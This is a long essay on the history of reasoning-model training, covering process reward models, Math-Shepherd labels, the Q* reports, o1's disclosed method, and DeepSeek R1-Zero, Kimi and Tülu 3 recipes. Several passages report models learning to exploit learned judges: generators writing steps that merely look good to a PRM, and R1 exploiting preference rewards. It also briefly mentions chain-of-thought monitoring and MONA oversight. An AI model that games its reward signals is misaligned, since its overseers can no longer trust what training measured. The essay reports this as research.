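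The project still had real links with oversight research. Lightman and colleagues cite Ought's post when they argue that process supervision is safer, and they thank Uesato for feedback. Jan Leike was a co-author. But the project also continued OpenAI's earlier mathematics research, and Cobbe and Kosaraju worked on both. Lightman said in his talk that the core questions of his team, MathGen, included whether language models could solve unsolved problems. He turned to alignment at the end of the talk. In December 2023, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) listed the PRM among techniques that make existing models more capable.

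Ought's argument is hard to apply to PRMs. Ought wanted people, or components that people understood, to judge each piece of work. A PRM is a neural network that imitates people's judgments, so a generator trained against it could learn to write steps that merely look good to the network. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) criticizes PRMs for this, saying they bring back the learned, gameable judge that automatic answer checks had removed. Some safety researchers have continued to develop the original idea separately. According to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, it is now also called MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". In MONA, overseers consider an action's long-term effects when deciding whether to approve it, but the AI doesn't learn from the action's later outcomes.

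### Step labels without people

Seven months after OpenAI released PRM800K, *Math-Shepherd* (Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues, 2023) showed how to get step labels without paying people to read solutions. Several of the researchers worked at DeepSeek. They took their definition of a good step from Monte Carlo tree search and cited the 2016 AlphaGo paper. One can estimate the value of a Go position by playing many games from it to the end and counting the wins. Similarly, the researchers cut a solution off after a given step, had a language model finish it several times, and counted how many attempts reached the known answer.

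If the *N* continuations end in answers *a*₁ to *a*_N and the right answer is *a*\*, the "soft" label for the step is

$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*)$$

The "hard" label is 1 if at least one continuation is right and 0 otherwise. In the apple problem, suppose the first step of one solution correctly says the father has 5 apples, and 6 of 8 continuations reach the right answer, which is 8. The soft label for that step is 0.75. The first step of another solution wrongly says 5 is the combined total, and one of its 8 continuations reaches the right answer by luck. The soft label for this step is 0.125, but both steps get a hard label of 1.

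Taking more samples makes this problem worse for hard labels. If a continuation from a wrong step has a 5% chance of reaching the right answer, the step gets a hard label of 1 in 19% of cases with 4 continuations, 34% with 8 and 81% with 32. When the researchers checked 160 steps by hand, hard labels based on their largest model's continuations were 86% accurate with 4 continuations and became less accurate as the number grew. They used hard labels anyway because these were simpler to train on, and soft labels didn't produce a noticeably better verifier.

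The labels also measure something different from what OpenAI's contractors judged. A correct step can lead into a calculation that the model usually gets wrong, and a wrong step can be easy to recover from. This difference may help a search program, which has to estimate where an unfinished solution is heading. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) says that typical reward models may overlook this. But using these labels abandons Ought's reason for supervising process, because they reward a step for leading to a good result, whether or not a person would endorse it.

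Peiyi Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions and used the labels to train PRMs. When Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, wrote 256 solutions to each problem, the results were:

| How to choose a solution | GSM8K | MATH subset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority voting | 88.0% | 39.4% |
| Outcome verifier | 91.8% | 40.4% |
| PRM with automatic labels | 93.2% | 44.5% |

The PRM's lead over the outcome verifier was larger on harder problems, which supports the explanation that difficulty matters. On MATH, automatic labels also beat PRM800K, which shows that other laboratories could build useful PRMs without OpenAI's labelling budget. This doesn't prove that automatic labels are better than human judgments, because the human labels covered solutions by GPT-4, whose writing differed from that of the models in this test, and the automatic dataset was four times as large.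 *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists three further projects, OmegaPRM, MiPS and ReST-MCTS, that estimated step labels similarly. Peiyi Wang and colleagues cite OpenAI's result as a reason to build a PRM, so OpenAI's paper probably encouraged this research even though its human labels turned out to be replaceable.

They also trained a generator against the PRM by reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not done, and gave a reward after every step. Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, improved from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH when it answered once, compared with 31.3% when the reward came from an outcome verifier. After this training, the PRM no longer beat majority voting at choosing among 256 solutions. On the MATH subset, the PRM had led by 37.3% to 35.1% before the training, but voting led by 42.3% to 41.1% afterwards. The researchers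 thought that the PRM was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger generator, and suggested retraining the two in turn. DeepSeek later left PRMs out of R1's training.

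## From Q* to o1, 2023–2024

OpenAI published its case for grading each step of a solution in May 2023 and released o1 in September 2024. Several people worked on both, but that doesn't establish that o1 grew out of the process reward model. OpenAI has never published o1's full training method, so any reconstruction has to rely on press reports, interviews that researchers gave after the launch, a short technical announcement and a list of credits. The best of this evidence suggests that the method was simpler than most outsiders had expected.

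### Q\* in the press

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within a week. Reuters then reported, in a story that RNZ ran as *OpenAI's latest breakthrough a threat to humanity, board heard* (2023), that several researchers had warned the board of a powerful discovery in a letter before the firing. The project was called Q\* (pronounced "Q-star"). According to an anonymous source, the new model could solve certain mathematical problems given vast computing resources, though only at the level of grade-school students. Reuters hadn't seen the letter and couldn't check what the model could do.

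Grade-school mathematics alone can't explain the excitement, because six months earlier OpenAI had published a system that solved 78% of a set of competition problems. If the source was right about the new model's level, the researchers were presumably impressed by how it had learned, or by how its results improved with more computation.

Reuters also reported that OpenAI had merged two teams, Code Gen and Math Gen, into an "AI scientist" team working on reasoning. Two named people confirm that a MathGen team existed. Lightman had identified it as his team in his July 2023 talk, and Alexander Wei, a core contributor to o1, later told Scientific American that he was on a team of that name. OpenAI therefore either kept the name after the merger or revived it later.

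The link between Q\* and o1 comes from Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher whom the company credits as o1's overall research lead. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* summarizes a podcast interview with him and describes a single line of work that was called Q-Star and Strawberry before it became o1. Tworek at first expected that scaling up this kind of reinforcement learning would lead directly to artificial general intelligence, but he now thinks more will be needed.

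TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you*, from August 2025, gives the fullest account of the teams and draws on interviews with Lightman and other named researchers. It traces o1 to MathGen, a team that was teaching models to solve competition mathematics around the time others at OpenAI launched ChatGPT. After the breakthrough of 2023, OpenAI set up a team under Daniel Selsam to take the work further, and the team became part of the larger o1 project. It was called Agents, a name that is a little misleading today, because OpenAI didn't then separate agents from reasoning models and simply wanted systems that could complete complex tasks.

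### What outsiders expected

The name Q\* started a guessing game. In reinforcement learning, Q\* is the standard symbol for the best total reward one can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the situation that follows, and γ makes later rewards count for less. A\* is a classic algorithm for finding the shortest route. It always extends the path with the lowest sum of distance covered and estimated distance remaining. *Possible OpenAI's Q\* breakthrough and DeepMind's AlphaGo-type*, a forum post written soon after the leak, passed on a theory that OpenAI had combined Q-learning with A\*, but said it had already been refuted.

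Code names are poor clues. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an interview from soon after o1's launch, Lightman said that, as far as he could tell, Strawberry got its name because someone in the room was eating strawberries when the project needed a name.

A more serious guess joined a verifier to a tree search over reasoning steps. Yao, Yu and colleagues had shown in *Tree of Thoughts* (2023) that GPT-4 could carry out such a search without further training. One of their tests was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, the search can go like this:

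1. GPT-4 proposes several first steps. One is 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13.
2. Another prompt asks GPT-4 how likely each set of remaining numbers is to reach 24.
3. The program keeps the five most promising sets and asks for the next step. From 6, 9 and 13 it can go to 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 6 and 4, and 6 × 4 = 24.

The search solved 74% of 100 puzzles, while GPT-4 with an ordinary chain of thought solved 4%. But the game is unusually well suited to tree search. Unlike a half-finished proof in ordinary language, a position in the game allows few moves and contains, in its remaining numbers, everything the next step depends on.

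*Tree of Thoughts* relied on a prompt alone to make GPT-4 evaluate its own steps. OpenAI had just trained a process reward model (PRM) that was much better at this. Replacing the prompt with a PRM would give a language model rough equivalents of AlphaGo's two networks. In the summer of 2023, OpenAI had also hired Noam Brown, who had spent years working on search in games. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the Allen Institute for AI and writes the newsletter Interconnects, guessed, sensibly given the public evidence, that Q\* combined process rewards with some kind of tree search.

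### What the researchers remember

The people who built o1 give a different account, which starts well before Q\*. Giambattista Parascandolo joined OpenAI in 2021 to work on reasoning. At an OpenAI event in October 2024, he showed slides from one of his first research meetings at the company. He had told GPT-3 that a shop sold 29 bags of potatoes and then 17 more in the afternoon, each weighing 7 kilos, and asked for the total weight. GPT-3 answered 46. When he told it to think about the problem first, it worked out that 203 + 119 = 322. In another test, he asked GPT-3 to count the objects in a list. It assigned a probability of only 2% to the correct answer, 14, but reached that answer when he had it go through the items one by one.

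Old slides are better evidence than memory, and if Parascandolo has dated these correctly, OpenAI was getting models to reason by prompting at about the same time as Google. That is another reason to think chain-of-thought prompting would have appeared even without any particular group. He found the prompts unreliable, and GPT-3 couldn't reason for long. Like McGrew, he noted that people rarely write down their thinking, and he says many hoped that reinforcement learning would let a model develop its own way of reasoning.

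The work took years, and Brown told Sequoia Capital that a lot of the research didn't work. Lightman spent most of his first two and a half years at OpenAI trying to improve models at mathematics, and his team built "various different bespoke systems" to do it. Then they trained a model with the new method, and it scored higher on their mathematics tests than any of those systems. Its reasoning also read differently, because when it got stuck, it would write that something was wrong, go back and look for another approach. Lightman had doubted that he would ever see this from a model that only predicts one token after another.

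He doesn't say which bespoke systems he meant. The PRM that picked the best of 1,860 solutions is an obvious candidate, because it was the team's main published result, but there may have been others. He was the PRM paper's lead author, and he remembers the new method as beating his team's earlier approaches. He doesn't describe it as an improved version of one of them.

Brown's account helps to explain why it worked. He and his colleagues had discussed at length how to get a model to backtrack and correct itself. Eventually they tried letting it think for longer, "at least as a baseline", and found that it developed these abilities without anyone designing them. Lightman recalls that Brown kept asking why they didn't let the model think for longer. Each time they did, the results improved.

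This is the best evidence for the game-search account, because a colleague is describing how a researcher from games changed what the team did. But Brown brought a conviction that thinking time was very valuable, not AlphaGo's algorithm. In the same interview, he says that Monte Carlo tree search suited Go but doesn't work in poker, and that o1 thinks longer in a much more general way.

Brown told Latent Space that he became convinced in October or November 2023, when OpenAI had "very conclusive signs of life". Pachocki says the first results that gave him confidence came in the middle of that year, and Reuters heard about Q\* in late November. These dates are consistent if progress was gradual, as Brown describes it.

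Even then, people at OpenAI disagreed about how much the results mattered. The company had less computing power than it does now, and any it gave to reasoning had to be taken from other work. One of Brown's colleagues left for a competitor before the launch, thinking OpenAI was overrating the method. The colleague told Brown that after o1 came out, the competitor redirected its whole research agenda towards the method. The story is second-hand and Brown has an interest in telling it, but it suggests that a laboratory could know something about the method and still not invest in it.

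Brown recalls that many of his colleagues were after data efficiency. OpenAI's launch announcement supports this, since it calls the training "highly data-efficient" before it mentions thinking time. Łukasz Kaiser gives the same motive, and he told the OpenAI Forum in 2025 that the work had begun a few years before the release.

Kaiser also gave the plainest description of the training. In pretraining, the text supplies the correct next token at every point. A chain of thought has no correct text to copy, and because the model produces it by sampling separate words, the usual training method can't work backwards from the answer through the words that led to it. Reinforcement learning gets around this by having the model write a chain of thought and an answer, checking the answer with a program, and reinforcing the correct attempts. Kaiser said the training has to start from a strong pretrained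 model, such as GPT-4, and that the problems were mostly mathematics and code. He was speaking in October 2025 about reasoning models in general, so his description may not fit o1 in every detail.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024, and described the method in a few sentences. A large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. The model learned to correct mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the current one failed. The announcement doesn't mention tree search or rewards for individual steps.

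One of the published examples is a cipher in which "oyfjdnisdr" stands for "think". Each pair of letters is decoded by averaging their positions in the alphabet. O is the 15th letter and Y is the 25th, which gives the 20th, T. F and J give H in the same way. In its chain of thought, the model tries anagrams and simple substitutions, tests them against the example and drops them before it finds the rule. It does this in one continuous text, without a separate program keeping track of the alternatives.

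Two OpenAI charts showed accuracy on AIME, the high-school mathematics competition, with one answer per problem. Accuracy rose with the amount of reinforcement learning in the first chart and with the computation spent on answering in the second. Both charts measured computation on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain required multiplying the computation. OpenAI didn't explain how it had varied the computation spent on answering.

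The results also make it possible to compare training with voting:

| Model | One answer | Most common of 64 answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model without this training, gained about 4 points from voting among 64 answers, but a single answer from o1 still scored far higher. Other differences between the models may explain some of the gap, since OpenAI didn't say which model it had trained to make o1. Even so, more sampling from a model like GPT-4o would not have come close to o1's score.

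OpenAI still used a form of verifier, however. When it sampled 1,000 answers to each problem and ranked them with "a learned scoring function", o1's score rose to 93%. OpenAI gave no result for a vote among 1,000 answers, so it's unclear how much of the last 10 points came from the scorer. It also didn't say whether the scorer judged each step or the whole solution. The scorer is the part of the announcement that looks most like a descendant of the verifiers of 2021 and 2023, but it was optional and ranked finished answers.

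OpenAI used a similar scorer at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. It gave o1 further training in programming, sampled many programs for each problem and submitted 50 of them. It chose the 50 using the contest's public tests, tests the model had written and a learned scorer. The chosen programs earned 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for 50 picked at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the score passed the gold-medal threshold. AlphaCode had entered contests in much the same way two years earlier.

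OpenAI also said that it could not train "any policy compliance or user preferences" onto the chain of thought, because it hoped to monitor the model's unaltered reasoning for signs of manipulation. In 2023 it had argued nearly the reverse, that process supervision was safer because it trained a model to write reasoning that people endorse. The new policy would still allow OpenAI to reward mathematically correct steps.

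### Did o1 search?

Many readers still took the announcement to imply that the method used search. On launch day, Jason Rute, who works on automated theorem proving, wrote in van Doorn's (2024) thread *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* that the approach reminded him of what worked in his field, a combination of test-time search and reinforcement learning.

Lambert went further in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*. He proposed that o1 generated several candidates for each reasoning step, scored them with a process reward model built into the same network, and continued from the best. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview, but he doubted that the model was larger than GPT-4o, so he supposed that customers were paying for candidates they never saw. He also thought the test-time chart implied a setting that OpenAI could turn up, such as the number of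 candidates. Another reason was that, in his experience, a model that writes one token after another sticks to its mistakes. An OpenAI representative had said that o1 was a model and not a system, but Lambert suspected that this description was incomplete.

Less than three months later, he argued the opposite in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*. A lecture by the computer scientist Sasha Rush had set out four possible explanations of o1, an approach that *o1 A Technical Primer* also follows:

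- **Guess and check:** sample many chains of thought and train on those that reach a correct answer.
- **Process rewards:** reward good steps during training.
- **Search, as in AlphaZero:** explore a tree of steps and learn from the result.
- **Learning to correct:** train on chains that make a mistake and then fix it.

Lambert now thought that "guess and check" and "learning to correct" could explain everything. His team had trained a model, Tulu 3, with rewards only for correct answers. When they let the training run much longer than was useful, the model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one answer. So a model that writes one token after another could at least appear to start checking its work without a PRM or a search tree.

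He also found a way to draw the test-time chart without any search. One can sample many answers to each problem, sort them by length and compare the accuracy of short and long ones. This has to be done carefully, because models write more on hard problems. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at an easy problem and 100 at a hard one (the numbers are invented):

| | Short answers | Long answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
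| Easy problem | 72 of 80 correct (90%) | 19 of 20 correct (95%) |
| Hard problem | 4 of 20 correct (20%) | 32 of 80 correct (40%) |
| All attempts together | 76% | 51% |
| Average of the two problems | 55% | 67.5% |

Longer answers do better on both problems, but pooling all the attempts makes them appear to do worse. Averaging problem by problem corrects this. Even then, the chart would show only that longer attempts succeed more often, not that making a model think longer improves its performance.

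Lambert's new view was still an outsider's reconstruction, but it better matches what OpenAI's researchers say. He quotes an OpenAI statement that the "aha" moment came when a model trained by reinforcement learning on its own chains of thought did better than one trained on chains written by people. Brown likewise told Sequoia Capital that the new abilities came from "a clean, scalable approach".

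The case against step-by-step judging during training is weaker than the case against search at answer time. Lambert still expected that OpenAI had used language models to find where a chain went wrong and write a corrected continuation, which he called close in spirit to process rewards. He could also imagine OpenAI using process rewards to create the first training examples. A reader of his post suggested that a developer could run a search during training, then join a rejected attempt and a better one into a single text that changes direction halfway. A model trained on such texts would appear to backtrack by itself, and nobody could tell from its answers that a search had produced the training texts.

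### The names on the list

OpenAI also published a list of contributors to o1. It has 21 "foundational contributors" and seven research leaders, followed by several longer groups. The names are in alphabetical order within each group, and OpenAI doesn't explain what each person did. Comparing the list with the authors of earlier papers gives the following overlaps:

| Earlier paper | Foundational contributors | Research leaders | Elsewhere on the list | Authors not on the list |
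| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's 2021 verifier paper | Cobbe, Kosaraju | Chen, Kaiser, Tworek | Bavarian, Hesse | 5 of 12 |
| DeepMind's 2022 comparison of process and outcome feedback | Song | none | Uesato | 7 of 9 |
| Google's 2022 chain-of-thought paper | Jason Wei | none | none | 8 of 9 |
| OpenAI's 2023 *Let's Verify Step by Step* | Cobbe, Kosaraju, Lightman, Sutskever | none | Baker | 5 of 10 |

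Five of the 21 foundational contributors had therefore worked on one of the two main papers about grading steps, a substantial share for such a narrow subject. The others had varied backgrounds. Brown had worked on games, Selsam on automated theorem proving, and Ilge Akkaya had joined OpenAI to work on robots.

The research leaders have a different background. Three of the seven, Chen, Kaiser and Tworek, wrote the 2021 verifier paper, and none wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Those three and a fourth leader, Wojciech Zaremba, had also worked on Codex. Pachocki and Szymon Sidor had helped build OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 using large-scale reinforcement learning and no tree search. Work on games may therefore have influenced o1 as much through this kind of training as through search. The verifier and Codex papers presented their methods mainly as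 ways to make models more capable, so the leaders' earlier work fits the engineering account better than the oversight one.

A name on the list shows that OpenAI credited that person with work on o1 and that the project had access to what they knew. With Lightman, Cobbe and Kosaraju among its main contributors, the o1 team knew how to build a PRM and what it could do. But this doesn't show that they used one to train o1, and in Lightman's own account a new method beat his team's earlier ones. Some overlap in staff was also likely whatever method OpenAI chose, because a company trying to improve mathematical reasoning will turn to the people who already work on it.

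Missing names are harder to interpret. Jan Leike, the alignment researcher most closely associated with *Let's Verify Step by Step*, isn't on the list (the Reimar Leike listed there is a different person). Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, four months before the launch, but Sutskever left the same month and is still listed among the foundational contributors, so people who left could still be credited. Leike probably had little direct part in building o1. We can't tell from his absence whether his arguments influenced the people who did, because OpenAI was crediting work on the project rather than the ideas behind it.

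OpenAI listed safety work under a separate heading, although four of the eight safety leads also have research credits. Uesato, whose DeepMind paper had argued for grading steps on safety grounds, is listed under safety, among the people who tested o1 for dangerous capabilities.

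## How other laboratories built reasoning models, and what they left out, 2024–2026

OpenAI's list of contributors shows who worked on o1, but not which of their methods the model needed. Other laboratories have described their methods in much more detail, including whether they used a process reward model (PRM) or a tree search. Comparing these accounts is the closest thing to an experiment on which methods deserve credit, although a messy one, because the teams had read the same papers and the later teams knew that o1 worked.

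### What was public before o1

Seven months before OpenAI announced o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek was training a language model on mathematics with reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) described a model with 7 billion parameters and a new training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

The usual algorithm, PPO, trains a second network called a value model alongside the language model. Partway through an answer, the value model predicts how much reward the answer will earn, much as AlphaGo's value network predicted who would win. The value model is usually about as large as the language model, and it is hard to train when the only reward comes at the end. GRPO saves a lot of memory and computation by removing the value model. Instead, it samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's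 average.

DeepSeek still used a learned reward model, which it trained on automatically generated labels, as in Math-Shepherd. In tests on a smaller model, rewarding every step worked better than rewarding only the whole solution. Reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

DeepSeek therefore had most of R1's training algorithm by February 2024. But it capped solutions at 1,024 tokens, which left no room for long reasoning. The training improved majority-voting accuracy without increasing the share of problems that the model solved at least once in many attempts. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but hadn't learned to solve new ones. Shao and colleagues suggested using tree search to explore more widely and better PRMs to provide more detailed rewards, but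 DeepSeek would abandon both within a year.

In July 2024, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how far repeated sampling alone can go. (The first author is Bradley Brown, not OpenAI's Noam Brown.) They gave a DeepSeek coding model real software problems from GitHub. It solved 15.9% with one attempt at each, and 56% when it had 250 attempts and unit tests picked out the successes. The best system with a single attempt had solved 43%. They found that the share of problems solved at least once, *c*, often follows a simple curve in the number of samples, *k*:

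$$c \approx e^{a k^b}$$

A curve of this form through the results for 1 and 250 attempts predicts about 27% for five attempts, and the measured figure was 29.6%. Five attempts per problem cost $10.80 in total, while one attempt per problem with GPT-4o cost $39 and solved 24%.

Extra samples helped much less without unit tests to check them. On MATH, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters found at least one right answer to 82.9% of the problems in 100 attempts and to 98.4% in 10,000. Over the same range, choosing an answer by voting or with a reward model raised accuracy from 40.5% to 41.4% at best. Part of the gap comes from lucky guesses, which count as right answers. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of the problems in one attempt and 57% in 10,000, and it probably hadn't learned to reason about most of them. Still, as the number of samples grew, the share of problems with at least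 one right answer clearly rose much faster than the share for which the available verifiers could pick one out.

In August, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested several ways to use a fixed amount of computation on a question. The researchers first trained a PRM on OpenAI's 800,000 human labels, but best-of-N easily found wrong answers that the PRM scored highly. They suspected that the labelled solutions, which GPT-4 had written, were too different from those of their own Google model, PaLM 2. Labels generated automatically by Math-Shepherd's method worked better.

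They then used the PRM to guide searches:

- **Beam search** continues only from the steps that the PRM scores highest. It clearly beat best-of-N when the budget was small, but often did worse when it was large.
- **Lookahead search** writes a few more steps before scoring each candidate. This is roughly how AlphaGo's kind of search would work with a finished PRM. For the same amount of computation, it generally did worst.

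The more powerful searches seem to have been better at finding solutions that the process reward model wrongly scored highly. No method made much progress on the hardest fifth of the problems. Choosing the method according to each question's difficulty helped, and could nearly match best-of-N with a quarter of the samples.

Another of their experiments was more like o1. They trained a model on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one, so that it learned to revise its own attempts. Its answers kept improving beyond four revisions, and revising worked slightly better than making the same number of separate attempts. But the model changed about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so it needed voting or a verifier to choose among its revisions.

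By August 2024, the public literature included reinforcement learning on written reasoning, an algorithm for doing it with relatively little compute, and a model trained to revise its answers. Nobody had published a model that learned to do all its exploring and correcting in one very long text while being rewarded only for a correct final answer.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek did this with R1-Zero, the experimental model that it described in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the procedure:

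1. Start with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. A short template tells it to write its reasoning first and then its answer, but says nothing about how to reason.
2. Sample 16 answers to each question, with 32 questions in each training step.
3. Have a program score the answers. For mathematics, it compares the final answer with the known one. For programming problems, it runs the code on test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, is for following the required format.
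4. Compare each answer's reward with the others in its group.
5. Adjust the model, and repeat for 10,400 steps.

Step 4 is the calculation from the apple problem, which subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result for answer *i* is its "advantage", *A*ᵢ. Suppose that a group has only four answers, each worth 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and leave the format reward aside. The advantages are:

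| Right answers in the group | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 of 4 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly discourages a rare failure. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, no answer differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the group. Training therefore depends on questions that the model sometimes gets right, which is one reason it has to start with a capable model.

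Step 5 increases the following quantity, where *G* is the number of answers in the group:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

The ratio ρᵢ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Raising the probability of a good answer increases the total, but only until the ratio reaches 1 + ε. This limit keeps one batch of answers from changing the model too much. The last term penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

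These formulas contain no term for steps of reasoning. If an answer is right, training makes all of it more probable, including any detours and corrections. Even so, the model began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often. Its accuracy on AIME, the high-school mathematics competition, jumped after 8,200 training steps, when DeepSeek raised the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. It ended at 77.9%.

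DeepSeek also compared its finished model, R1, with GPT-4o on problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, and GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711. Voting among 16 answers barely helped GPT-4o, even though together they used more tokens than one answer from R1. R1's advantage therefore didn't come from extra computation alone. A model can build on its earlier attempts within one long answer, while separate answers may repeat the same mistake.

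R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. These initially lowered accuracy on AIME to 59.0%, which DeepSeek attributes to their small number, but further training raised it to 79.8%.

DeepSeek also used learned judges to train R1 on tasks other than reasoning. It trained one reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers to judge helpfulness and another on 106,000 labelled examples to judge safety. InstructGPT had made this kind of training standard, so research on learning from human feedback contributed to R1, though not to its reasoning. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because R1 started to exploit them when the training ran longer.

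### What DeepSeek tried and dropped

DeepSeek tested both PRMs and tree search early in the project. It gives three reasons for dropping PRMs:

- It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale. Shao and colleagues had noted that about 20% of OpenAI's carefully made step labels were wrong.
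- A model in training learns to exploit the PRM. Retraining the PRM to keep up takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but dropped them because the benefit was too small for the extra computation they required in large-scale reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek modeled its tree search on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. It had the language model divide its answers into marked steps, searched over those steps with the help of a value model, and trained both models on the answers the search found. Because text has so many possible continuations, DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each branch, and the search then tended to settle on mediocre solutions. The value model, which guided every step, was also hard to train. AlphaGo's value network had improved round after round, but DeepSeek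 couldn't reproduce that with text. Search with an already trained value model could still improve answers, but repeated rounds of search and training didn't keep improving the language model.

DeepSeek cautions that its failed attempts don't prove that either approach can't produce a good reasoning model. The attempts do show that the work on games and on grading steps influenced what DeepSeek tried. Both lines of research meet the test of documented use for DeepSeek's early experiments, but not for R1-Zero's final recipe.

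Peiyi Wang was the first author of *Math-Shepherd*, a paper on process reward models (PRMs), and a core contributor to *DeepSeekMath*. According to R1's credits, he and Daya Guo then showed that rewards for final answers alone could produce long chains of thought, and together they created R1-Zero. Like Hunter Lightman at OpenAI, he had worked on PRMs before moving to a simpler method.

### Kimi k1.5 and Tülu 3

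Moonshot, another Chinese company, also used no tree search, value function or PRM (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025). But *Kimi k1.5* describes long reasoning as an implicit search. A search program keeps a tree of possible steps and records which ones look promising. Writing those steps and records one after another turns the tree into a single text, and a language model can learn to write such a text itself. The number of tokens then corresponds to the number of positions that a Go program examines.

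This gives the game-search account more credit than a list of components would, because the idea of exploring alternatives survived without the program that managed them. But this is an interpretation of what the model does, and R1-Zero learned similar behavior even though its team built no such theory into its training.

Moonshot's recipe differed from R1-Zero's in two ways. Moonshot prepared the model with examples of long reasoning before reinforcement learning, and it trained a reward model to check free-form answers, because a simple program may not recognize that (*x* + 1)² and *x*² + 2*x* + 1 are the same answer. The reward model was a learned verifier, like the one OpenAI built in 2021, but its task was much easier because it compared answers with a known solution, while OpenAI's verifier had to judge them without one.

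Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR, in *Tülu 3*, which the Allen Institute for AI released that November. They started with a model already trained on instructions and preferences, then trained it further using a program that checked its answers instead of the usual reward model. They credit earlier research that had done this for mathematics. In 2022, STaR had already rewarded reasoning that led to correct answers. *Tülu 3* extended the approach to other tasks, such as following precise instructions, and made the code and data public.

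RLVR raised the largest version's MATH score from 59.9% to 67.3%. The model had scored 63.4% before preference training, so nearly half of this gain only made up for that earlier loss. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), calls the RLVR stage small, with about 10,000 prompts, and says that researchers now see it as a precursor to models like R1.

| | DeepSeekMath | Tülu 3 | R1-Zero | Kimi k1.5 |
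| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published | February 2024 | November 2024 | January 2025 | January 2025 |
| Worked examples before reinforcement learning | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Reward for reasoning | learned model | automatic check | automatic check | automatic check, with a learned model for free-form answers |
| Separate value model | no | yes, as part of PPO | no | no |
| Rewards for steps | yes, in tests | no | no | no |
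| Tree search | no | no | no | no |

*Tülu 3* rewarded correct answers but still produced an ordinary chat model, so knowing to use that reward was evidently not enough. R1-Zero, by comparison, trained for far longer, allowed much longer answers, and started directly from a pretrained model instead of one that had already learned to answer briefly.

### What the copies show about credit

R1-Zero and Kimi k1.5 confirm that a strong reasoning model needs neither a PRM nor a tree search, but they are much weaker evidence of how people discovered the method. GRPO, the algorithm that trained R1-Zero, first appeared in a project that used a learned reward model and tested rewards for individual steps. That project built on Math-Shepherd, which cited OpenAI's work on process supervision. Some of the experience DeepSeek brought to R1 therefore came from research on grading steps. However, it is hard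 to argue that GRPO needed this history. Its purpose was to avoid the extra computation of a value model, and it works with any kind of reward, so a team that had never built a PRM would have had the same reason to invent it.

The teams that published in January 2025 also benefited from coming after o1. They could skip much of the argument OpenAI had gone through about whether the method deserved scarce computing power. They knew roughly what success looked like, which makes it easier to keep going when early runs fail.

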